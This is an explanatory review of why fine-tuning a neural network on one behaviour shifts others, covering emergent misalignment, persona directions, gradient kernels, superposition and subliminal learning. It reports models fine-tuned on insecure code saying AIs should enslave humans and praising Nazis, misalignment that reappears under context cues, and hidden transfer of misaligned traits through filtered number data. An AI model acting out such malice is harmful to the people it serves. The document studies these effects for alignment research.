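# Shared internal representations as a cause of linked dispositions in neural networks

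## What are linked dispositions, and what could link them in a trained network?

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Someone who flatters their boss, neighbours and dentist has a disposition to flatter. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, have dispositions in this behavioural sense. A model may tend towards flattery, caution or deceit whatever the topic. Developers shape these dispositions by training and would like to adjust them one at a time, but training that changes one behaviour often changes others, including behaviours that appear nowhere in the training data.

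### The insecure-code experiment

Most research on the subject starts from a result that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made public in February 2025 and later described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They took GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind. Unexpectedly, it also sometimes responded to harmless questions unrelated to code by saying that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology, or giving dangerous and illegal advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that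 they were at odds with human values. The original GPT-4o gave none. The group named the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the group picked after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On a further 48 pre-registered questions (fixed in advance), the rate was about 6%. In the peer review file published under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the group replied that the 48 questions were there to show that the effect does not depend on the original eight, and that its exact size matters less than its existence. That seems fair as a defence of the effect's existence, but its size matters a good deal for judging how strongly dispositions are linked, and 6% is the better starting figure for that.

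The rate also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and almost zero in weaker models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on 12 open models (whose weights anyone can download) and saw the effect consistently in only two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that even within one model, the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question.

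Comparisons with other models narrow down the cause of the effect. A model trained on the same kind of tasks with secure code stayed well behaved, so coding data alone was not responsible. A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with those requests but showed no comparable malice on harmless questions. The insecure-code model showed such malice but typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Willingness to help a bad actor and unprompted malice were therefore largely separate in these models, although both would be called "bad behaviour" in ordinary speech.

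The comparison that has mattered most for theory keeps the assistant's insecure code but changes the user's request, so that the user asks for code with vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes. With this change, misaligned answers to the evaluation questions largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues took this as a sign that the broad change is produced by the intent the model infers behind the assistant's replies during training, and that the content of the replies is not enough.

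One of the referees for *Nature* preferred a less psychological reading, in which the educational requests are strong, benign contextual cues that override the broad generalization, and the result does not require a model that perceives intent. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data, then added cues from the training prompts to the evaluation questions, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes. Misaligned answers reappeared, so in that model the educational framing had confined the broad change to a context without preventing it. This supports the referee's view that context matters, but the supposedly benign cue brought out the misalignment instead of overriding it.

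### How an answer comes to count as misaligned

GPT-4o also judges the answers, using two prompts given in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One asks it to rate how well an answer agrees with human values, from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned). The other asks it to rate only coherence, also from 0 to 100, so a cruel but lucid reply can score 100. Each score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gives each one, rather than the single number it outputs. If it puts 70% on 10 and 30% on 40, the score is 19. The researchers drop answers with coherence below 50 and count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The misalignment rate is therefore a share of the coherent answers, and an unpleasant reply with an alignment score of 45 does not count as misaligned.

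The group tested the judge on another model that they had instructed to be either evil or helpful and harmless, and it told the two apart. Its scores also broadly agreed with the group's own impressions, with some failures. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a stricter grader on 44 prompts and still found the effect. Their grader ignores a model's stated wish for more power unless the answer is malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical. Small differences in rate deserve less trust, because agreement was moderate when Schreiber and Goldstein had two different models score the same 100 answers on a scale of their own (0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

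Even with better judging, a single alignment score would combine many dispositions. Cruelty, deceit and a taste for lawbreaking all lower it, so we cannot tell from a low score which of them changed. Betley and colleagues therefore also ran two standard benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common human falsehoods, and Machiavelli, which measures breaches of ethical norms in social decisions. The insecure-code models differed markedly from the control models on both, which is better evidence that several distinct behaviours had changed.

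### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's set, has 671 billion of them. Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the reply in the training example. It does so in gradient steps. If $w$ stands for all the weights and $L$ for the loss, the simplest kind of step is

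$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ records how much the loss would rise for a tiny increase in each weight, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A weight whose increase would raise the loss goes down a little; a weight whose increase would lower it goes up. All the trainable weights move at once.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can be very short; Schreiber and Goldstein's run on insecure code took 43 gradient steps.

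Researchers often leave the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank matrix that they add to a weight matrix. The new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it of rank $r = 32$, the rank that Schreiber and Goldstein used, holds about 262,000. Far less will do. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with adapters of rank 1 on just nine of its layers. Whatever the broad change consists of, it fits into a very small alteration.

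A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations change. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer (a stage of the calculation) for a given token (a word or piece of a word). An activation direction is a fixed vector in the same space, and how far an activation extends along it can encode a property. In a toy model whose activations have two components, if the direction $(1, 0)$ encodes sarcasm, then an activation of $(3, 4)$ has 3 units of sarcasm, regardless of its second component. Real activations have thousands of components, and many properties seem to lie along a single direction, though nothing guarantees that a given property does.

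A persona direction is an activation direction that represents a character or a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one way to find such a direction, called a persona vector, by averaging the model's activations when it displays a trait and when it doesn't, then subtracting one average from the other.

Trait covariation, or entanglement, is the tendency of several traits to change together. Psychologists measure it across people. For a network, the natural equivalent of a group of people is a set of training runs, or a set of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during one run. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes the same model twenty times on different data and measures deceit and flattery in each resulting model. If the models with more deceit also tend to show more flattery, the two traits covary. Comparing insecure-code models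 with their controls provides weaker evidence, because it shows that several behaviours changed but not whether they would change together across many different trainings.

### Three causes, one claim

Human traits covary partly because of shared genes and shared development. Networks have neither, so we have to look to their training for what could make their traits covary. Betley and colleagues do not settle the cause of their result, but one hypothesis they offer is that the same internal features drive a variety of harmful behaviours. Later work supports a fuller explanation with three parts: parameter sharing, simplicity bias and persona directions.

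Parameter sharing is the use of the same weights to produce many different behaviours. The weights that help GPT-4o complete a Python function also help it answer someone who is bored, so a gradient step that improves the fit to insecure code can also change the reply to the bored user. This follows almost from the way networks are built, but it gives little indication of what the change will be. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model (one with no training as a chat assistant) on their insecure code, it began to answer every question with code, harmless or not, which is also spillover but has nothing to do with malice.

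Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to reach some solutions that fit the data, in some sense the simpler ones, before others. The insecure-code data contains no questions about boredom or world domination, so the data alone doesn't determine how the model should answer them. Both a narrow solution (write bad code, otherwise behave as before) and a general solution (behave badly everywhere) fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow solution if researchers add a suitable term to the loss, but that the general solution was measurably more stable and more efficient. If that holds widely, ordinary training will tend to reach the general solution even where a narrow one is available.

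Persona directions are meant to explain why the broad change makes the model act like a villain rather than, say, become less competent in general, which neither cause explains. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that decomposes activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Adding one of these directions, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them. On this account, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data pushes the model along a direction that already represents a kind of character, so the model also takes on that character's other behaviours.

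The three ideas combine into one claim: shared weights make spillover possible, simplicity bias makes it likely, and persona directions determine which traits change together. The last two may overlap. If a direction for a malicious character already exists, training can fit the data with a small shift along it, which could be why the general solution is the simple one. Each part of the claim could still be wrong on its own. Narrow solutions might turn out to be just as easy to reach under realistic training conditions, in which case parameter sharing would give only weak and patchy links. Or there might be many persona directions instead of one, and traits would then move in loose clusters.

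The three causes are distinct from correlations in the training text. People and fictional characters who do one kind of harm often do others, and a network that learns to predict text will learn this pattern. The pattern clearly influences persona directions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) lists the passages of pretraining text that most activate the toxic persona latent, and they are largely quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a scheming fictional bride. Such text supplies the content of what is shared but doesn't explain why it is shared. A lookup table of the same text would contain the same correlations, but editing one entry would leave the others unchanged. The three causes are an attempt to explain why an edit to a network spreads.

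An experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* partly separates the two. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section on murder in California's penal code), and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. The filter caught only the associations that the researchers and two language models had thought to list, so some meaning may have slipped through, but it's hard to see how a reader could infer a malicious character from the remaining numbers.

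## Why does training on one behaviour change others at all?

The same weights produce a model's code and its reply to a bored user, so training on the first can change the second. We can calculate the size of this change for one small gradient step.

### The effect of one gradient step

Let $f(x; w)$ be some number that a model with weights $w$ computes for a prompt $x$, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. Suppose training uses example 1 alone, with a loss $L$ that depends on $f(x_1)$. By the chain rule, the gradient step is

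$$\Delta w = -\eta\, L'(f(x_1))\, \nabla f(x_1).$$

If the step is small, the output on some other example changes by roughly its own gradient times the step:

$$\Delta f(x_2) \approx \nabla f(x_2)\cdot\Delta w = -\eta\, L'(f(x_1))\;\nabla f(x_1)\cdot\nabla f(x_2).$$

The inner product at the end, $K(x_1,x_2)=\nabla f(x_1)\cdot\nabla f(x_2)$, is the neural tangent kernel. It has one term for each weight, and a weight contributes only if both outputs depend on it. The output on example 1 changes by the same formula with $K(x_1,x_1)$ in place of $K(x_1,x_2)$, so the spillover as a share of the intended change is

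$$\frac{\Delta f(x_2)}{\Delta f(x_1)} \approx \frac{K(x_1,x_2)}{K(x_1,x_1)}.$$

Take a model with three weights that computes $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Prompts for behaviour 1 have the features $(a,1,0)$ and prompts for behaviour 2 have $(a,0,1)$, so the behaviours share the first feature, with strength $a$, and have one private feature each. The gradient of $f$ is simply $x$, which gives $K(x_1,x_2)=a^2$ and $K(x_1,x_1)=a^2+1$. Trained from zero on behaviour 1 alone, the model changes on behaviour 2 by

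$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+1}$$

as much. That is 0.5 at $a=1$ and 0.9 at $a=3$. In this model the ratio is exact after any number of steps, because every step adds a multiple of $(a,1,0)$ to the weights. The weights $(0,1,0)$ would produce behaviour 1 with no spillover, but gradient descent from zero never reaches them (they are also larger than the weights it does reach, for the same output on behaviour 1).

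Changing the features of behaviour 2 to $(-a,0,1)$ flips the sign of the ratio. Training that strengthens behaviour 1 then weakens behaviour 2 by as much as it strengthened it before, even though the two behaviours still share a weight.

In a real network, the spillover is zero only if millions or billions of terms cancel, so some spillover is close to certain. It could still be negligible, because two random vectors with a million components typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, and the gradients for unrelated prompts might not be much better aligned. The calculation therefore explains why spillover is possible, but its size has to be measured.

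### When the calculation holds for fine-tuning

For a single small step, the formula requires little more than a smooth network. Over a whole training run, the gradients change, so the kernel from before training may no longer predict the network's changes well. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give two conditions for using one kernel throughout. The change in the network's output must stay close to the straight-line approximation above (linearization), and the gradients must stay close to their initial values (fixed features).

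They tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in masked words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. Eight of the tasks, including judging whether a review is favourable, consistently met the conditions. They chose the thresholds by hand and made them fairly lenient, counting linearization as holding if the straight-line model recovered half of the improvement from real fine-tuning. The tasks that failed tended to have prompts that did not read like natural text, and one prompt was just a colon. This fits their theory that the approximation works when the model needs only a mild adjustment, as it does when it can nearly do the task already.

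The formula still contains an inner product when fine-tuning uses Adam or LoRA, but both complicate it. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient component, and Malladi and colleagues showed that the kernel then becomes $\nabla f(x_2)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_1))$. They also proved that LoRA leaves the kernel almost unchanged if the adapter's rank is large enough and training with plain gradient steps already met the two conditions. Rank-1 adapters are enough to produce emergent misalignment, but their rank is far too low for this guarantee to apply.

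How far this carries over to chat models is uncertain. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, cite empirical support for linearization in pretrained language models, but they also warn that small differences in weights can produce large differences in behaviour in such nonlinear networks. Insecure-code training also changes GPT-4o's behaviour substantially, taking it to over 80% insecure code. It may be enough to make the weaker assumption that the ranking of which examples influence which others stays roughly stable during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that earlier work on language-model fine-tuning has validated this assumption. Even if this assumption fails, the total spillover is still a sum of small steps, each of which follows the formula with the gradients at that step.

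### Influence between examples in language models

The earlier work in question is by Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives a fuller account of it. They split the one-step change in a model's log-probabilities into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y\mid x_2) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_2)\;\mathcal{K}(x_2,x_1)\;\mathcal{G}(x_1,y_1).$$

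The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the correct answer, and it drives the update. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$, now a matrix because the model has many outputs, determines how that update affects predictions on other examples. The term $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one, so when one reply becomes more likely, others become less likely.

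Ren illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a "4", but has almost no effect on its predictions for a 0. The kernel here matches human judgments of similarity, since many handwritten 4s look like 9s.

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from datasets of human preferences. During training, they tracked the probability of 14 kinds of reply to 500 of the training prompts. Nearly all of these kinds of reply were never paired with those prompts in training. Rephrasings of the correct reply first became more likely, then less likely as probability shifted to the correct reply itself. Ungrammatical strings became steadily less likely.

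In the result closest to trait spillover, a model fine-tuned on questions A and B with their answers also became steadily more likely to give B's answer to question A, a pairing that makes no sense and appears nowhere in the data. Ren hypothesises that this is one source of hallucination. He infers the strength of the kernel in these runs from how similar the replies are, so the experiment confirms the pattern the formula predicts more than the formula itself. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also starts refusing harmless ones that resemble them.

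For emergent misalignment, the nearest thing to a measurement of the kernel uses activations. The link between the two is simple. Consider one weight matrix in the network, and let $h$ be the activation that enters it and $\delta$ the sensitivity of the output $f$ to what leaves it. The gradient for that matrix is $\delta h^\top$, so its contribution to the kernel, for one token from each prompt, is

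$$(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\,(h_1\cdot h_2).$$

Prompts with similar activations will therefore tend to influence each other more, unless the first factor is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the activations for training prompts and evaluation prompts overlapped in Qwen 2.5 models before narrow fine-tuning. The greater the overlap, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the activations of the two groups, while random directions showed almost no such relation. The original activations alone also explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in later misalignment scores across evaluation questions. These are correlations from LoRA training, one layer at a time, but they suggest that much of the unevenness in emergent misalignment is already present in how the model represents the questions before fine-tuning.

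### More features than dimensions

The activations for two prompts may overlap because the prompts have something in common, or because the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the latter *superposition*. A space of $N$ dimensions has only $N$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than $N$ features, some of their directions must overlap.

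*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the toy model, which compresses a list of features $f$ into a shorter activation $x=Wf$, then estimates the original features as $f'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ show how much each feature leaks into the estimate of another. When few features are active at once, the leaks seldom cause errors, and training packs features more densely.

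The toy models can arrange five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Each feature's direction is then 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. Moving the activation one unit along the first feature's direction raises the readings for its neighbours by $\cos 72^\circ\approx 0.31$ and lowers those for the other two by about 0.81. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and a negative $b$ can cancel small positive ones. Fine-tuning could upset this balance by moving activations along the first feature's direction on prompts where that feature used to be absent, or by moving them further than $b$ can cancel. The neighbours would then become active even though nothing in the prompt warrants it.

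This suggests an explanation of emergent misalignment. If training on insecure code strengthens features that lie at a small angle to the features for malicious behaviour, it will also strengthen the malicious ones. *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (2026), by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, gives an account of this type, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the existing explanations.

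Superposition can explain the side effects of narrow training only if related features sit closer together than unrelated ones. If the network packed features together only to save space, the side effects should be random, and training on insecure code would be as likely to produce unrelated, harmless habits as praise for Nazis. The side effects that Betley and colleagues found are far more coherent. Researchers can test whether related features are closer by measuring the angles between features for malicious behaviour and features active on the harmful training data, then doing the same for harmless training data. If the features active on the harmful data are consistently closer, the overlap has as much to do with meaning as with lack of space. *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that its networks are tiny and that it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

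### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, the training data has some recognizable connection to the behaviour that changes. Cloud and colleagues removed that connection in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which also includes the experiment described earlier with numbers from an insecure-code model. In their main design, they use a prompt or fine-tuning to give a "teacher" model a preference for owls, then have it generate sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" on the remaining numbers, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student then names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning.

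They also proved a theorem about it, for a student that takes one small step. Let both models start from weights $w_0$ and let the teacher's weights be $w_0+\varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction of the change that gave it the trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)d$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of gradients of all the outputs. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

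$$\delta w = \eta\varepsilon\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta w\cdot d = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J(x)d\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A small enough training step on $x$ moves the student towards the teacher, or leaves it where it is if the two already agree on $x$ to first order. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by $\lVert\delta w\rVert^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta w\cdot d$, where $\delta w$ is the student's step and $\varepsilon d$ is the teacher's offset from their shared starting point. This change is negative for a small enough step. If $d$ was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that penalises not loving owls, then the student's step lowers that loss too. Both results hold whatever $x$ is about.

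The assumptions are strict, however. Teacher and student must start from the same weights, so that the same $J$ applies to both. Both changes must be small, and the student must imitate the teacher's full outputs. In the main experiments, the student takes many steps and trains only on numbers sampled from the teacher and then filtered.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied multi-step training in a small digit classifier. The student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs, which don't correspond to any digit, yet it averaged 55% accuracy on digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for copying the teacher and for recognizing digits were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Such a small alignment can presumably matter because it usually has the same sign, so its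 effect accumulates while the rest of the updates largely cancel out. Accuracy varied from 26% to 76% between runs.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that in chat models, a prompt such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as adding one fixed vector to its activations would, a technique known as steering. Training the student on the teacher's numbers then shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they undid the shift along that direction, over half of the student's new preference disappeared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) steered the teacher directly, and part of the vector reappeared in the student at the same layers where it was added to the teacher.

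### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights, as one would expect from the theorem. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on activations. A steering vector taken from Qwen makes Qwen's biased numbers easier for Qwen to predict, but a vector for the same trait in OLMo makes those numbers harder for OLMo to predict. The association between numbers and animals seems to be largely specific to each model.

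More recent evidence weakens this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested thousands of teacher–student pairs of small Pythia and OLMo models, varying the starting weights, the training text and its order. It counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. Transfer occurred in every condition, though in Pythia it was much weaker without a shared base model.

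| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out all the students that did not beat the controls, so they make the lower rows look better than they should. In OLMo, sharing the starting weights helped no more than sharing the training text (median rises of 2.1 and 3.4 points, respectively). Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary for transfer, and they may not be the main reason that using the same model helps.

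Some of the signal is visible in how often the biased teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so transfer in larger chat models may depend more on the order of the numbers.

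These findings count against the theorem as a full explanation of subliminal learning. They barely weaken the case for parameter sharing, because whichever model wrote the numbers, training a student to write 87 slightly more often would not make it prefer elephants unless its own weights connected the two.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs when the student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train one model on another. But the student then learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. Removing 43 such names from the loss cut the transfer sharply. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, and almost none when a 160-million-parameter Pythia taught a 410-million-parameter one.

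Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs Adam and low-rank adapters, but Tang and colleagues obtained it in a small Pythia model with plain gradient steps on all the weights, at a much higher learning rate.

### What parameter sharing does not predict

Even where the data looks unrelated, there is a pattern to which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that the ones that transferred were mostly ones for which steering also worked. Neither worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. They propose that a student always learns the teacher's vector, even a random one, but that the student's behaviour changes only if the vector already means something in the model. Tang and colleagues saw a similar correlation in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after controlling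 for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

Related traits also change together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher with one trait affects a student's answers about others, and found that the traits formed clear clusters. Similar traits rose together early in training and began to separate later. In experiments on misalignment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines the direction of the student's change, while the data determines how far the student moves in that direction.

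The gradient calculation does not predict these effects in advance. Once the inner product for a pair of behaviours has been measured, for instance on the first step of training on insecure code, the calculation correctly gives the effect of training one on the other. But it doesn't explain why the inner product is large for one pair and small or negative for another. The formula is equally consistent with the chat model's malice and the base model's habit of answering every question with code. The connection between insecure code and cruelty in the chat model's weights depends on what the model had learned to represent before fine-tuning.

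## Why does training settle on a broad change when a narrow one would do?

A network with billions of weights can learn to write insecure code without behaving badly on other topics, even though those topics share weights, because the changes to the weights can cancel out everywhere else. Training rarely finds such changes. The usual explanation is that the broad solution is simpler, but researchers mean several different things by "simple".

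### What "simple" can mean

A solution is simple in one sense if it fits the data with a small change to the weights. This kind of simplicity is the easiest to measure, using the squared norm of the change, which is the sum of the squares of all the individual weight changes.

A solution can also be simple because training reaches it early. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of a network's predictions early in training. The network learned more complex functions only later.

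A solution is "flat" if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, explains that the noise in gradient training steers it away from sharp solutions and towards flat ones, which tend to compute simpler functions. Part of this bias towards simpler functions may come from the architecture rather than the training method. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how often random weights that fit the data would compute a given function. The estimate correlated well with how often gradient training arrived at that function.

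Lastly, a simple solution may be one with a short description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of compressing data in two parts:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost of describing the rule} + \text{cost of describing the data, given the rule}.$$

Suppose every training question is medical and every answer is bad. The rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice on medical questions and good advice elsewhere" predict these answers equally well, so the extra condition adds complexity without improving the predictions. If the data also contains good advice on other topics, the condition does improve them. On this theory, a network moves to the more complex rule only when the improvement outweighs the added complexity, so which rule it learns depends on the data.

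The preference for simplicity can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on classifiers whose inputs had several features, each sufficient to give the right answer. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others left it perfect. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a related result for small networks, using another definition, in which a function is simple if it depends on only a few directions in the input. But these classifiers were relying on features of their inputs, whereas a language model being fine-tuned has already learned an enormous number of its own features, which affect what is simple for it.

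### The price of leaving other behaviour alone

We can work out the size of the change with the three-weight model from earlier. With the shared feature at strength $a=3$, prompts for behaviour 1 have features $(3,1,0)$ and prompts for behaviour 2 have $(3,0,1)$. We want the output on behaviour 1 to go from 0 to 1.

If behaviour 2 is free to change, the smallest weights that produce the required change in behaviour 1 are $(0.3, 0.1, 0)$, with a squared norm of 0.10. They also raise behaviour 2 to 0.9. If behaviour 2 has to stay at zero, the smallest weights are about $(0.16, 0.53, -0.47)$, with a squared norm of 0.53. The squared norm is more than five times as large for the narrow change because it can make little use of the shared feature, which changes behaviour 1 the most per unit of weight, and it needs a large negative weight to cancel that feature's remaining effect on behaviour 2.

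For any $a$, the ratio of the two squared norms is

$$\frac{(a^2+1)^2}{2a^2+1}.$$

This is 1 when the behaviours share nothing, 1.3 at $a=1$ and 5.3 at $a=3$. So the more two behaviours overlap, the harder it is to change one without the other.

Training reaches the smallest solution here because that solution lies on the line that gradient steps on behaviour 1 follow. The training procedure doesn't explicitly favour small weights. In a real network the path isn't straight, so experiments are needed to determine whether training still ends at a small change.

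### Why the strongest shared structure comes first

A model with one layer of weights learns everything in its data at roughly the same pace. Adding a second layer changes this, even in a deep linear network, where the two layers could be multiplied together into one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the learning equations for such a network, $\hat y = W^2W^1x$, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*.

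In their running example, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the network learns to predict properties such as moving, flying or having petals. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Each mode has a singular value $s$, which measures how much of the data the mode accounts for.

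If the weights start out very small, the strength $a$ with which the network has learned a mode follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The factor $a$ appears because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other. While both layers are tiny, almost nothing happens, and then growth compounds. A mode with twice the singular value compounds twice as fast. The time to learn it, starting from a strength of $\varepsilon$, is about

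$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a mode with $s=2$ takes 3.8 units of time to learn and one with $s=1$ takes 6.9. In a single-layer network the formula has no $1/s$ factor, and the times become 7.6 and 6.9, so the stronger mode is no longer learned faster.

In fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the harmfulness common to all the replies should be a stronger mode than the details of any one reply, so a network of this kind would learn it first. But all the replies are also about medicine, so the strongest mode could equally be "harmful" or "harmful about medicine". Learning the strongest mode first doesn't determine which of the two the network learns.

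A different result in the same paper bears on this more directly. Suppose a trained network learns that a pine has some new property, and that only the weights from the hidden layer to this property change. The network then predicts the property for another item $j$ with strength

$$\hat y_j = \frac{h_j\cdot h_{\text{pine}}}{\lVert h_{\text{pine}}\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is an item's activation in the hidden layer. This has the same form as the spillover ratio $K(x_1,x_2)/K(x_1,x_1)$, with activations in place of gradients. Early in training, the network represents all items alike, and the new property spreads to most of them. Later it spreads only to close relatives. Children show the same shift: young children readily extend a new fact about one animal to distant relatives, and older ones are more selective.

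The theory does not imply that better-trained language models should generalize more narrowly, because it compares stages in the training of one network, not different networks. Betley and colleagues found much more emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in weaker models, possibly because a weak model fails to notice that the code is insecure. The theory also assumes small initial weights in both layers, which may not hold for a LoRA adapter. The adapter is likewise a product of two matrices, but in the usual recipe only one of them starts at zero, and the other starts at random values that need not be small.

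### Why shared pathways beat separate ones

Shared structure has a further advantage when it competes with separate structures to do the same job. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks with gates that switch parts on or off for each input. Their main task has $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, and the network must learn a mapping for each pairing, or route. It could use a separate hidden pathway for each of the $M^2$ routes or one pathway for all of them. Both arrangements can reach zero error.

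They don't learn at the same speed, because a weight that lies on many routes receives a gradient from each. If $P$ routes share each hidden pathway, the strength $B_2$ of the hidden layer grows as

$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\left(S - B_2B_1^2D\right),$$

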